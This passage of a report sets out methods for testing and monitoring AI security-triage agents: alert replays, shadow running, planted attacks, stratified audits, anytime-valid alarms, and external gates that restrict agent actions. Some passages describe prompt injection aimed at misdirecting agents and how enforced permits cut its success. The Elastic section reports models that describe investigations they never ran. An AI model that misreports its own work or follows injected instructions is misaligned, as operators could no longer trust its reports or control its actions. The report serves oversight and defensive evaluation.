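|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 | 6.9 | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 | 10.0 | 4% |

An analyst working a ticket for the second time already knew what had happened, so the agent looked very fast when the ticket had first been worked by hand, and lost most of its advantage when it was used first. Alternating the order stops this from favouring one side overall, but does not remove the effect. Comparing only first attempts gives a time saving of 37%, but this compares four tickets worked by hand with four different tickets worked with the agent. In a buyer's trial, no analyst should judge the same alert twice.

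### A trial on the buyer's own past alerts

A trial on past alerts needs no new software in the live environment except read access to the logs. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) reports on Prophet Security's advice to test whether an agent reaches reliable verdicts in the buyer's environment, and whether it withstands attackers and changes over time. That is good advice from an interested party, but the buyer still needs a procedure that the vendor cannot steer. One that follows from the problems in the earlier sections would be:

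1. Split past alerts by date. The vendor may tune the agent on the earlier ones. The test uses only later ones, which the vendor has not seen.
2. Draw a random sample of the later alerts, and add every attack that the SOC knows of from the same period, whoever found it. Keep the two groups apart when calculating rates.
3. Fix the product. Record the release, model, instructions, tools and permissions, and allow no changes until the test ends. If the vendor has to repair something, start again on fresh alerts.
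4. Write down the measures and the pass marks before anyone sees a verdict. At a minimum, these are recall and specificity for each main type of alert.
5. Have two analysts label each alert without seeing the agent's verdict or each other's. A third settles disagreements. Alerts that remain in dispute stay in the results as a range.
6. Have other analysts judge the same alerts under ordinary working conditions, so that the agent has human performance to compare with.
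7. Run the agent on all of them, and compare its verdicts with the analysts' alert by alert.

Splitting the alerts by date can expose a decline in performance on later alerts, like the one in the REFINE experiments. A random split would hide this decline because alerts from the same week, or the same intrusion, would fall on both sides of the split.

Setting the measures in advance prevents a vendor from testing many and then featuring in its sales presentation one that showed a difference by chance. Suppose a product is no better than the analysts, and the vendor compares them on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference. The chance that at least one will do so is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

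Labelling is the main expense. Two analysts who each label the same 1,000 alerts would need 167 hours in total at five minutes an alert, and hard cases take far longer. The cost is one reason buyers skip labelling and use the decisions already in the case records. Those decisions would make the comparison unfair, because a SOC mostly knows about the attacks its analysts escalated, which puts their recorded recall close to 100%. Fresh verdicts from analysts who never handled the cases avoid this problem, although the test will still lack the attacks everyone missed at the time.

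#### Comparing the agent with people

Suppose the trial includes 100 attack-related alerts. The agent escalates 92 and the analysts 84. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Analysts escalated | Analysts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 83 | 9 |
| Agent closed | 1 | 7 |

The 83 attacks that the agent and the analysts both caught, and the seven that both missed, do not help to decide which is better. Of the other ten, the agent caught nine and the analysts caught one. If the two were equally good, each of the ten would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the verdicts as if they came from two separate sets of 100 attacks would give about 8%, because it ignores that both sides faced the same easy and hard cases. Pairing the verdicts therefore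 gets more information from the same set of labels, which are expensive to produce.

The buyer should run the same comparison on the harmless alerts, since an agent could catch more attacks than the analysts just by escalating more alerts of every kind.

A buyer who wants to replace a human check often needs to know only that the agent is not much worse. Finding no significant difference does not establish this. If the agent and the analysts had each caught four attacks that the other missed, their recall in the trial would be equal, but the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly five or six percentage points either way, so the agent might still miss five more attacks in every 100 than the analysts. The buyer therefore has to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable and collect enough attacks for the whole interval to fall within that margin.

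#### Hindsight in replayed alerts

An agent tested on past alerts may have access to the answers. If analysts closed an alert in September and a tester replays it in October, an agent that reads closed cases, as Elastic's do, could look up how they closed it. The tester therefore has to hide every case closed after the date of the alert.

Outside services are harder to restore to their state at the time of an alert. VirusTotal cleared the 3CX app in March 2023, but anyone replaying the alert now would see many antivirus engines identify the file as malware. An agent that escalated the alert would show only that it can read those results. A tester can save the service's answers when alerts arrive and use them in the replay, but few SOCs will have saved them for past alerts.

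Replays can also make an agent look worse than it is. Many organisations delete detailed logs after a few months, so a search that would have found something when the alert was raised returns nothing in the replay. An agent that closes alerts after empty searches will then close more alerts than it would have at the time.

### Shadow running

Shadow running avoids these problems because the agent judges live alerts with the same logs and outside services that an analyst would have at that moment. The SOC handles the alerts as usual. The agent's verdicts have no effect and are stored in a file that the analysts on duty cannot open.

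During the test, the agent's permissions, not only its settings, should prevent it from affecting operations. Its account needs to be able to read logs but not close cases, disable accounts or send messages. The software should also save each verdict with a timestamp before the SOC reaches its own decision, in a place where the vendor cannot edit it. Otherwise the buyer can't rule out that someone corrected a verdict after the outcome was known.

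Shadow running reveals faults that a replay on tidy, exported data would miss. Permissions may block a tool, a data feed may arrive an hour late, or the agent may fall behind when 2,000 alerts arrive in ten minutes. The trial should last long enough to include a few ordinary disruptions, such as a software rollout, the end of a financial quarter or a holiday period, because harmless behaviour changes most at these times.

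The buyer still needs labels showing which verdicts are correct. When the agent and the SOC disagree, a reviewer should examine the alert without knowing which verdict was the agent's. Some of the alerts that both closed also need review, because an attack that both missed would not appear among the disagreements.

Shadow running cannot show how relying on the agent's verdicts would affect analysts, because the analysts never see them. An agent might do well in shadow, but the SOC as a whole might then perform worse once tired analysts start accepting its closures. A buyer could test for this in a further stage by showing the verdicts to a random half of the analysts and comparing how many attacks each half catches.

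### Seeded attacks

Shadow running has to wait for real attackers, whereas a tester who plants attacks controls their number and timing.

Airports have long used the same idea to test baggage X-ray screeners. Real weapons are so rare that a screener may never see one, so software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was fictional. If not, the software records a miss. Supervisors can then measure the detection rate under ordinary working conditions.

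Testers can check a security agent by writing made-up records into the log system or by running a harmless version of an attack on a real computer. Writing records is quicker, but it tests only the agent, and the records may leave out details that a real attack would have produced. Running the harmless attack is slower, but it also tests whether the logs record it and whether a rule raises an alert.

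#### Choosing what to plant

The test should cover the kinds of attack that would do the buyer the most damage, and each kind has to be quite narrow because block rates can differ widely between variants of the same attack. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports data from Picus, which sells attack simulations and runs them in its customers' live environments. Picus simulates Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from Windows computers. Customers' defences blocked it 94% of the time when it read passwords from the usual place in memory, 17% when it read them from other parts of memory and 3% when it read them from the computer's registry, a database of settings.

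These figures concern automatic blocking, not triage, and they come from a vendor whose business depends on finding gaps. But the tool and the goal were the same in all three cases. A tester who planted 100 copies of the familiar method and reported the result as "password theft" would have badly misled the buyer about the other two methods.

The tester should also plant harmless events that resemble attacks, such as an administrator doing something unusual for a good reason. Without them, an agent that escalated every odd event would get a perfect score.

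#### Placing the attacks

Seeded attacks should not share features that identify them as part of the test. If they all come from one machine at nine on a Monday, the agent (or an analyst) may learn to recognise the tester. If the company's asset database lists the computer used for seeding as "attack simulation", a good agent will rightly close all of its alerts, just as Moosmann and colleagues' analysts were right about the vulnerability scanner. The tester therefore needs to use ordinary computers and accounts, launch attacks at random times, and hide the list of planned attacks from the vendor and the analysts on duty.

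Someone who has the list of seeded attacks must be reachable at all hours, because an analyst who thinks a seeded attack is real may reasonably shut down a server. The airport software avoids this problem by immediately revealing that the threat was fake. In a SOC, the tester has to step in after the escalation but before anyone takes a disruptive action.

If analysts close the cases from seeded attacks as "authorised test, harmless", an agent that reads past cases may learn to close cases of real attacks too. After the test, the tester should keep the seeded cases out of the agent's history or record them there as attacks.

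#### Scoring the results

Some planted attacks will raise no alert. Suppose the tester runs 125 attacks, 100 of them raise alerts, and the agent escalates 95. The agent's recall is 95% of the attacks that raised alerts, but the organisation noticed only 76% of all the attacks. Both numbers matter, but a vendor is responsible only for the first. An attack that raises six alerts should count once. It should count as caught if the agent escalates any of those alerts soon enough for someone to respond, within a time limit set before the test.

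If an agent catches 95 of 100 planted attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is about 89% to 98%. This interval applies only to the kinds of attacks planted, in roughly the same proportions. If the test used 20 attacks of each of five kinds, the agent could have caught all 80 of four kinds and only 15 of the fifth. Its recall for the fifth kind would then be 75%, with an interval of 53% to 89%. That might make it unsuitable for that kind of alert but still suitable for the others.

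#### Elastic's tests of language models

Elastic has published an example of seeding, which it uses to choose among language models for its own agent. Its engineers plant a simulated intrusion in a working copy of their product. In the simulation, a genuine-looking program called BluetoothService.exe loads a malicious file on a Windows server. The engineers then give each model 21 requests about the incident, three for each of seven skills, ranging from clear to vague. They change only the model between tests. With more than two dozen models, this produces over 500 recorded conversations.

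Elastic scores the trace as well as the answer. One request is to check the malicious file with VirusTotal. A model that declares the file malicious without making the check gets at most six out of ten, even if it is right, under Elastic's rule of "no tool call, no credit". The judge, a person or another language model, sees the answers under labels such as "Model A" to keep a preference for one developer from affecting the marks. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately from quality. It found that the ranking of models changed from one skill to another, and that some models described an excellent investigation without carrying it out.

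A buyer could copy most of this test, but its scores do not measure recall. All 21 requests concern one intrusion, and several name the attack or the server, whereas a triage agent has to notice a problem without being told. Because the attack is always real, a model that escalates too readily loses few points. The cap is also more lenient than its name suggests, since an answer with no supporting evidence can still earn more than half marks.

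The malicious file also creates a small contamination problem. To avoid handling real malware, Elastic gives it the fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless file that every antivirus engine reports as malicious so that people can test their software. The fingerprint is the same everywhere and widely published, so a model could have learned it in training. A model that identified the file as a harmless test would be correct, but it would be marked wrong because Elastic's answer key lists only "malicious". Buyers who plant attacks should check that nothing in them would let an agent recognize the test, and should replace them after a few uses.

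## Measuring missed attacks after deployment

Even a careful trial with planted attacks measures the agent only as it was during the trial. After deployment, the alerts, the product and the attackers keep changing, so the buyer needs a way to notice if the agent starts to miss more attacks. Those missed attacks are hidden among the alerts it has closed.

In the running example, an agent with 95% recall and 95% specificity closes 284,730 alerts in 30 days, and 15 of them concern attacks. The obvious check is an audit, in which an analyst investigates a random sample of closures again from scratch. If the analyst audits 1,000 closures, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, there is only about a 5% chance that the sample contains even one of the 15. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 57,000 audits. (The exact figure is nearer 51,500, because an auditor would not draw the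 same alert twice.)

Even 57,000 audits would measure recall imprecisely. They would cover a fifth of the closures and find about three of the 15 missed attacks. An analyst who found three could conclude only that the agent had missed between 4 and 40 attacks, and that its recall was between 88% and 99%.

### The audits that SOCs run now

Real audits are usually far smaller. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security provider Expel checks its own analysts' work. Expel uses ISO 2859-1, a factory inspection standard that sets how many items in a batch to examine and how many defects to accept. On a day with about 500 alerts, Expel audits 20 and passes the day if it finds no more than four defects. A team that mishandled one alert in ten would pass on about 96% of days. That pass rate may be tolerable for faults in procedure, which are much of what Expel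 looks for. But the sample would be far too small for finding missed attacks, because auditing 20 of the example agent's closures at random each day would find about one missed attack every two and a half years.

Some companies check more. Analysts at the vendor Intezer review a random 5% of all alerts (Tevet, 2025, *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*). At that rate, the example SOC would audit about 14,000 closures a month, with a 54% chance that at least one was a missed attack. PwC, which sells a tool for reviewing security tickets, says the usual sample is about 10%, which would raise the chance to 79%.

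A run of clean audits is therefore weak evidence. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes how the Swiss provider InfoGuard applies the factory standard to analyses drafted by AI. The SOC checks more closely after failed batches and less closely after a series of good ones. This makes sense for common faults, but missed attacks are rarer. For the agent with 60% recall, a random audit of 1,000 closures finds no missed attacks about two times in three, so the chance of three clean months in a row is 28%. The SOC might then relax its checks on an agent that misses two attacks in five. The scheme partly guards against this by setting a very low tolerance for overlooked serious incidents and reviewing critical cases much more often than minor ones.

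### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewing some groups of cases at a higher rate than others is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. Suppose the SOC gives each closure a risk score. In this hypothetical example the score is rather good, and the 5% of closures with the highest scores contain 12 of the 15 missed attacks. About 3,600 random audits in that group give the same 95% chance of finding a missed attack as 57,000 random audits across all closures. If the auditor never repeats an alert, about 3,150 are enough. Spread over the month, 3,600 audits are 120 a day, which takes ten hours of work daily.

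Such a score can use several signals from the traces, including closures without evidence, disagreement between repeated runs on the same alert, and programs the agent has never seen before. The agent's confidence is a poor measure by itself, because the score would put its confident mistakes in the low-risk group.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) of Amazon measured how much labelling this kind of sampling can save. One of their tests used a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, of which a classifier got 0.44% wrong. Random sampling would need about 2.6 times as many labels to estimate the error rate as precisely as 500 labels stratified by the classifier's prediction and version. Also favouring cases with riskier scores within each group raised the figure to 6.3. But an error rate of 0.44% is more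 than 80 times the share of missed attacks among the example agent's closures. The grouping also has to relate to the errors. Stratifying gained nothing when the researchers grouped handwritten digits by the classifier's answer, and *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) warns that badly chosen strata can do worse than random sampling.

#### Correcting for uneven sampling

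An auditor who samples risky closures more heavily finds a higher share of missed attacks than the whole queue contains. The correction is to weight each missed attack by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated missed attacks = sum of 1/πᵢ over the missed attacks found

Here πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select closure i. An attack with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four attacks when it is selected, because the audit selects only a quarter of such attacks on average.

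Suppose the SOC audits 3,600 of the 14,236 high-risk closures and 400 of the 270,494 others. Each high-risk closure has about a 25% chance of selection and a weight of about 4, while each of the others has a 0.15% chance and a weight of 676. A typical month's audit finds three missed attacks in the high-risk group and none elsewhere, for an estimate of 12. But in about one audit in 225, the sample would also include one of the three missed attacks among the other closures, and the estimate would rise to nearly 690. The estimates average out to the correct 15 over many audits, but a SOC manager has only one audit's estimate each month.

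The best split of the work depends on its purpose. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on recognising spoken keywords, uses a standard formula called Neyman allocation to estimate a rate as precisely as possible:

share of audits for group j = wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) / sum of the same quantity over all groups

where wⱼ is the group's share of the cases and pⱼ its error rate. For the example, this sends 31% of the audits to the high-risk closures and 69% to the rest. A SOC that wants to catch intruders should concentrate almost entirely on the high-risk group, whereas one that wants to estimate recall should do most of its auditing elsewhere. The saving is also much smaller for estimating recall. The risk score cuts the audits needed to find a first missed attack by a factor of 16, but those needed for a given precision by only about 2.5. And the formula requires each group's miss rate, which the SOC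 can only guess from earlier audits.

#### Why some audits must come from the low-risk group

If the auditor checks only closures with high scores, the audit will miss attacks that were wrongly given low ones. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this problem in 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of the 223 a fraud probability below 1%. They estimated the fraud rate from labels for 2.5% of the payments, running each method 1,000 times. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so in only 63%, 65% and 82% of runs for the three methods that used the model to choose payments, and in 92% with uniform random sampling.

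Each of these methods gave every payment some chance of selection, even those that looked safe. Wu and colleagues suspect that most samples still contained few or none of the 39 confident mistakes. Such a sample gives an estimate that is too low and no sign that the estimate is uncertain.

The 400 audits in the example's low-risk group are enough to detect a large failure of the score. If 1% of the supposedly safe closures were attacks, the audits would find at least one 98% of the time. But 400 audits are too few to confirm that the group contains only three missed attacks. Even if they find none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.75% on the miss rate, or about 2,000 attacks.

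### Correcting a second model with human labels

A second model could review every closure, which is roughly what PwC's tool does for security tickets. On its own, that gives the buyer another model's opinion. Prediction-powered estimation, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human labels to correct the second model's average error:

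estimate = average model label over all cases + average of (human label − model label) over the cases that people checked

Labels here are 1 or 0. The method requires no assumption about how good the model is, but people must check a random sample of the cases.

Suppose the second model reviews all 14,236 high-risk closures and labels 8% as not justified by the evidence in the trace. An analyst reviews a random sample of 500 without seeing the model's labels and marks 30 (6%) as unjustified. The model marked 35 (7%) of the same 500. Its rate is one percentage point too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the share of unjustified closures is 8% − 1% = 7%.

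The method is worthwhile here because the analyst and the model disagreed on only 11 of the 500 closures. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the analyst's labels alone. The analyst would have had to label about 1,150 closures to get that precision without the model.

The gain depends on the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human labels, which is about 0.68 here. Arawjo recommends using a second model only if this figure is at least 0.4, and considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved roughly equals this squared correlation. The example saves a little less, 57%, because the plain formula gives the model's labels full weight. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) refines the formula by lowering that weight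 when the model is poor.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, uncorrected model scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was almost perfect.

#### Why the correction fails for missed attacks

Missed attacks are much rarer than unjustified closures in this example. Suppose the second model reads all 284,730 closures and flags eight of the 15 missed attacks, along with 1% of the harmless alerts, for about 2,850 flags. An analyst who labels 1,000 random closures will most likely find no attacks and about ten false flags. The corrected estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, or about 1,750 missed attacks, whereas the analyst's labels alone would have set an upper limit of about 850. The squared correlation is below 0.002, far under Arawjo's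 minimum.

The same model would be much more useful as a risk score. If analysts audited all 2,850 closures it flagged, they would read fewer alerts than in the stratified audit and could find eight missed attacks instead of three.

### Looking at the results every week

A SOC that monitors an agent will want to check the results every week, but ordinary statistical tests do not account for repeated checks. Suppose it tests every Monday whether the share of unjustified closures has risen, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each test uses only that week's closures, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. If each test uses all the data so far, the chance grows more slowly because the tests share data, but it still reaches about a third after 50 tests and keeps rising. The team would soon learn to ignore the alarms,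 as the power-station operators in Axelsson's example did.

An ordinary 95% confidence bound on the missed-attack rate has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone checks it, so repeated checks make an error more likely. An anytime-valid bound solves this by keeping the chance of ever being wrong at 5%, however often someone checks. It has to be wider at any one moment, so it takes longer to confirm a real decline in the agent's performance.

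A simple method of this kind suits attacks that the buyer plants regularly. Suppose the trial found a recall of 95%, and the buyer wants to know if it falls to 80%. The buyer keeps a running score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 after each planted attack that the agent catches and by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each miss. Each factor is the probability of that result at 80% recall divided by its probability at 95%. While recall is still 95%, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the buyer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the agent is in use.

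If recall falls to 80% at the start, the alarm comes after about 25 planted attacks on average, or five weeks at five a week. Earlier catches delay the alarm, so after 20 in a row, the agent would have to miss five in a row to set it off. The buyer should therefore restart the score after every product change, although each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

#### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

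Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a bound of this kind with a second model's labels. Their method first calculates an upper bound, U₀, on the error rate under the conditions in which the deployed model is known to work. During use, it calculates an anytime-valid lower bound, Lₜ, on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

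Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

If the average error rate never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit that the user sets. This holds no matter how poor the second model is, because the human labels correct its average error.

The researchers gave the method one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to a classifier's images, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A third method, which used no labels during monitoring, never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with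 about 530 for the method that used only true labels. The delay between passing the limit and the alarm was therefore 20% shorter in the first experiment and 12% shorter in the second.

These gains are useful but modest, even though the researchers mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which would be high for a SOC. The alarm came earlier with more accurate second models, but a poor one can delay it. This is because the combined estimate can fall below zero or rise above one, and the bound has to allow for that wider range.

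Security data may also break the method's assumption that the labelled cases at each step are independent random draws from the same stream as the unlabelled ones. One intrusion can raise dozens of related alerts, and analysts tend to choose which cases they check, which causes what medical researchers call verification bias. The method also needs labels that are correct and arrive in time. With one random audit per step, the example SOC would need about 19,000 steps on average to find one missed attack, so the method suits more common faults, such as unjustified closures.

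Because the method tracks an average since monitoring began, it also reacts slowly to sudden changes. Suppose 2% of closures are unjustified for 50 weeks, then a broken data feed raises the share to 10%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the true average takes just over seven weeks to cross the limit, not counting any statistical delay. A weekly figure would show the jump at once. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for lasting declines, so a SOC would need a separate check for sudden faults.

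### Combining the signals

No single measure covers both rare misses and everyday faults, so a buyer needs several. One workable arrangement would be:

| Signal | Who supplies the label | How soon | What the SOC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of closures | An analyst who had no part in the original decision | The next day | Treats a confirmed miss as a live incident and searches for similar closures |
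| Incident discovered later | The incident responders | Weeks or months | Traces it back to closed alerts and adds them to the test set |
| Planted attacks | The tester | Within a set time limit | If the running score reaches 20, has people check every closure of that kind |
| Share of unjustified closures | The second model, with a random human sample | Weekly | If it rises past the tolerance, looks for a broken feed or tool and audits more |
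| New version of the product | Analysts who review changed verdicts | Before release | Keeps the old version if the new one misses more attacks |

Audits should be daily because a missed attack may still be in progress, and a monthly audit would give the intruder up to another month. In the example, auditing 120 high-risk closures and 13 others takes about 11 hours a day, on top of the 42 hours that analysts spend on escalated alerts. Software should select the cases at random within each group, as it does at InfoGuard, so that nobody can steer the audit away from awkward cases.

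One confirmed miss is enough reason to act without waiting for a statistical test. If an agent closed an alert about a real attack because the program involved was signed, the SOC should reopen other recent alerts that the agent closed for the same reason. People should also check any new alerts the agent closes for that reason until the SOC has fixed the cause.

Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* defines false negatives as closed alerts that should have led to incidents. To find them after a later incident, responders have to list the computers and accounts the intruder used, then look up every alert about those computers and accounts from before the discovery. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* points out that many SOCs deliberately close low-severity alerts without investigating them, so attacks missed among them never lead to better detection.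 If the agent does the same, the audit has to include those closures too.

### Retesting after a product change

Dropzone AI reports that it monitors its agent's performance after every update for immediate shifts and long-term trends. It tracks precision and recall as rolling averages over several periods, partly to keep a sudden spike in errors from distorting the results. This is reasonable for common errors, but two missed attacks in one week may be the only warning a buyer gets, and averaging could hide them. Checking after the update also means testing the new version on customers' live alerts.

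A buyer can test the new version before switching to it by running it in shadow mode alongside the old one. The comparison needs few labels because, as in the trial against human analysts, only the alerts on which the two versions disagree can show which is better.

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent give different results on 1% of a week's 70,000 alerts. Reviewing those 700 alerts would take analysts about 58 hours. They should start with the alerts that the old version escalated and the new one closed, because any new misses will be among them. Some of the 700 differences will be due to chance, so the buyer should also run the old version twice on the same alerts. If those two runs differ on 0.9% of alerts, the update changed very little.

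A week contains only about 70 attacks, so this comparison is weak evidence about rare kinds of attack. The buyer should also repeat the planted attacks, especially those that would do the most damage. The new version's overall recall remains unknown, because it depends on the attacks that both versions closed.

An agent needs retesting after changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, and after large changes on the buyer's side, such as the new software that disrupted REFINE. Vendors may not announce every change, so a buyer can require the agent to record its exact version with each verdict, and can rerun a small fixed set of stored alerts every night. If many verdicts on those alerts change at once, something in the product has probably changed.

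### Attacks that no audit of closures can find

An audit of closed alerts cannot find an attack that raised no alert. Planted attacks can reveal gaps in the detection rules, but only for the kinds of attack someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, analysts have to search the logs without waiting for an alert (threat hunting).

An audit also cannot find an attack that the auditor, like the agent, takes for harmless. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts recognised 79% of the attacks. If auditors do equally well, and their audits lead to an estimate of 12 missed attacks, the true number is about 15. This correction assumes that auditors recognise the attacks the agent missed as often as they recognise other attacks. That is optimistic, because the auditor and the agent see much the same evidence. In the first week of the 3CX attack, even a careful auditor might have agreed with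 the decision to close the alert.

Using a second model to review the agent's decisions may not help much either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the models it tested as judges mostly kept their verdicts when given new context. Those models judged the safety of text rather than security alerts, but a second model that ignored local facts in the same way would be a poor check on an agent.

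The SOC can measure how well its auditors detect attacks by mixing known attacks and some escalated alerts into the closed alerts they review. The mix also hides the agent's verdict, whereas auditors who receive only closed alerts know the verdict on all of them and may expect them to be harmless. If the auditors recognise 40 of 50 known attacks, their recall is about 80%, at least for attacks of those kinds.

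A SOC can also find missed attacks by rechecking its closed alerts when others publish new information about an attack, because an alert that looked harmless at first may then look different. When CrowdStrike reported the 3CX attack, any SOC that had kept its closed alerts could have searched them for the app's name and version in a few minutes. The search would have found any matching alerts that an agent had closed the previous week, including those an auditor had approved.

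## Limiting what an agent may do and widening its authority in steps

If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the intruder may have been inside for a week by the time the SOC reopens it. A buyer can limit the damage in advance by restricting what the agent may do. The buyer can sometimes prove that the agent stays within those restrictions, even though nobody can prove that all of its verdicts are right.

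### Proofs about decisions in robotics

In robotics, "verifiable autonomy" has an older and stricter meaning that involves mathematical proof about a machine's choices. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, divides trustworthiness into at least two parts: whether a robot works reliably, and whether it is trying to help people rather than harm them. Proofs about choices mainly address the second part.

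*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a method in which engineers write the decision-making part of the machine as an explicit set of beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker, a program that explores every path another program can take, then tries all combinations of incoming information and tests each run against a logical rule. It returns any run that breaks the rule as a counterexample.

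One of their examples is a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. The rule is that the robot believes it can leave an area only if it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot can satisfy this rule and still abandon a survivor its sensors missed under the rubble. The proof covers only what the robot chooses, given its beliefs, because nobody has a complete enough model of the world to prove more. Similarly, the researchers could not prove that a satellite stays on course, since a broken fuel line can push it off, but they did prove that it will form the intention to return if it believes it is off course. One attempted proof failed and exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

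The equivalent rule for a security agent would be never to close an alert that it believes indicates an attack. An agent that wrongly judged the 3CX app safe would have closed the alert without breaking that rule.

Even this limited kind of proof isn't possible for a language model, because it has no explicit list of beliefs and plans for a model checker to explore. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) suggests that when the decision-maker is opaque, engineers may instead be able to check its behaviour while it runs. For a security agent, that means putting a separate program, here called a gate, between the model and the tools. The model proposes an action, and the gate allows or refuses it according to fixed rules.

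Writing the same rules into the model's instructions is much less effective than enforcing them outside the model. *AIRGuard* (2026) tested both approaches against attacks meant to misdirect an agent. Instructions alone reduced the attackers' success rate from 22% to 17%, while outside enforcement reduced it to 4%. Outside enforcement also lowered the agent's usefulness score from 86% to 75%.

### One set of rules

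Suppose a SOC lets its agent isolate computers from the network under four rules:

1. The agent may isolate only workstations.
2. It may isolate at most five in any 60 minutes.
3. Each isolation ends after 60 minutes.
4. It may never isolate a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network.

When the agent requests to isolate a machine, the gate looks the machine up in the company's asset list and counts the isolations in the past 60 minutes. If it allows the request, it sets the timer for releasing the machine. The gate checks Rule 4 against a separate list, so a domain controller is still protected if someone has wrongly entered it in the asset list as a workstation.

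Whether the gate allows an action depends on whether the action is an isolation, whether the asset list records the machine as a workstation, whether the machine is on the list of domain controllers, and how many isolations occurred in the past hour (zero to five). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 combinations. A tester can try them all and confirm that the gate allows only five.

The rules also limit the total damage. Each isolation ends within 60 minutes, and the gate allows at most five in any 60-minute period, so the agent can never have more than five machines isolated at once. Even if an attacker took complete control of the agent, the firm would lose at most 5 × 24 = 120 workstation-hours a day to its isolations.

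Small changes can break this proof. If rule 2 said "five per clock hour", the agent could isolate five machines at 1:59 and five more at 2:00. If the gate handled two requests at the same instant, it might read a count of four for each and approve both. The gate therefore has to finish one request before it starts the next.

The proof also rests on several assumptions:

- The agent has no other way to isolate a machine, such as a password of its own.
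- The asset list and the list of domain controllers are correct.
- The clock, the counter and the release mechanism work.
- Nobody can change the gate or its rules without the buyer's approval.

None of this shows that an isolated workstation was infected, or that the agent caught every attack. An agent could obey all four rules by closing every alert and never isolating anything. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* makes the same point about permission tiers, which such an agent would never exceed. The gate should also cover closures. For example, it could block the agent from closing an alert about a domain controller, or one for which no search returned a record. These checks would prevent some careless closures, though not every wrong one.

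Limits can also help an attacker, who might set off five false alarms to use up the hour's allowance before starting the real attack. When the gate reaches its limit, it should pass further requests to a person instead of discarding them.

### Measured results from enforced rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) created AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask a person, take a different action or have the model reconsider. They tested it on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars, but not on security agents. With hand-written rules, the household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions, though its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for tasks that take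 ten seconds or more.

The result for code is less clear. The paper reports that the rules intercepted over 90% of risky programs, but its counts come to 333 of 422, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw. People who inspected the 333 judged 58 of them harmless.

More recent systems were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a signed permit for every action. A permit covers one kind of action on one resource, expires quickly and allows a fixed number of uses. For an agent built on GPT-5.4, this cut the attack success rate from 33% to zero across 949 attacked tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about seven percentage points. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Each test was run only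 once, so part of the difference in ordinary tasks may be chance.

With an older model, GPT-4o, 5% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these aimed only to make the agent write something, which a gate that controls actions cannot stop. Such a gate would not stop a false "harmless" verdict either, since the verdict is only text until someone relies on it. AgentCap's most distinctive check may also be hard to use in a SOC, because it rejects a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, if the value appears only in untrusted text. A security agent usually learns which address to block from logs, which attackers can influence.

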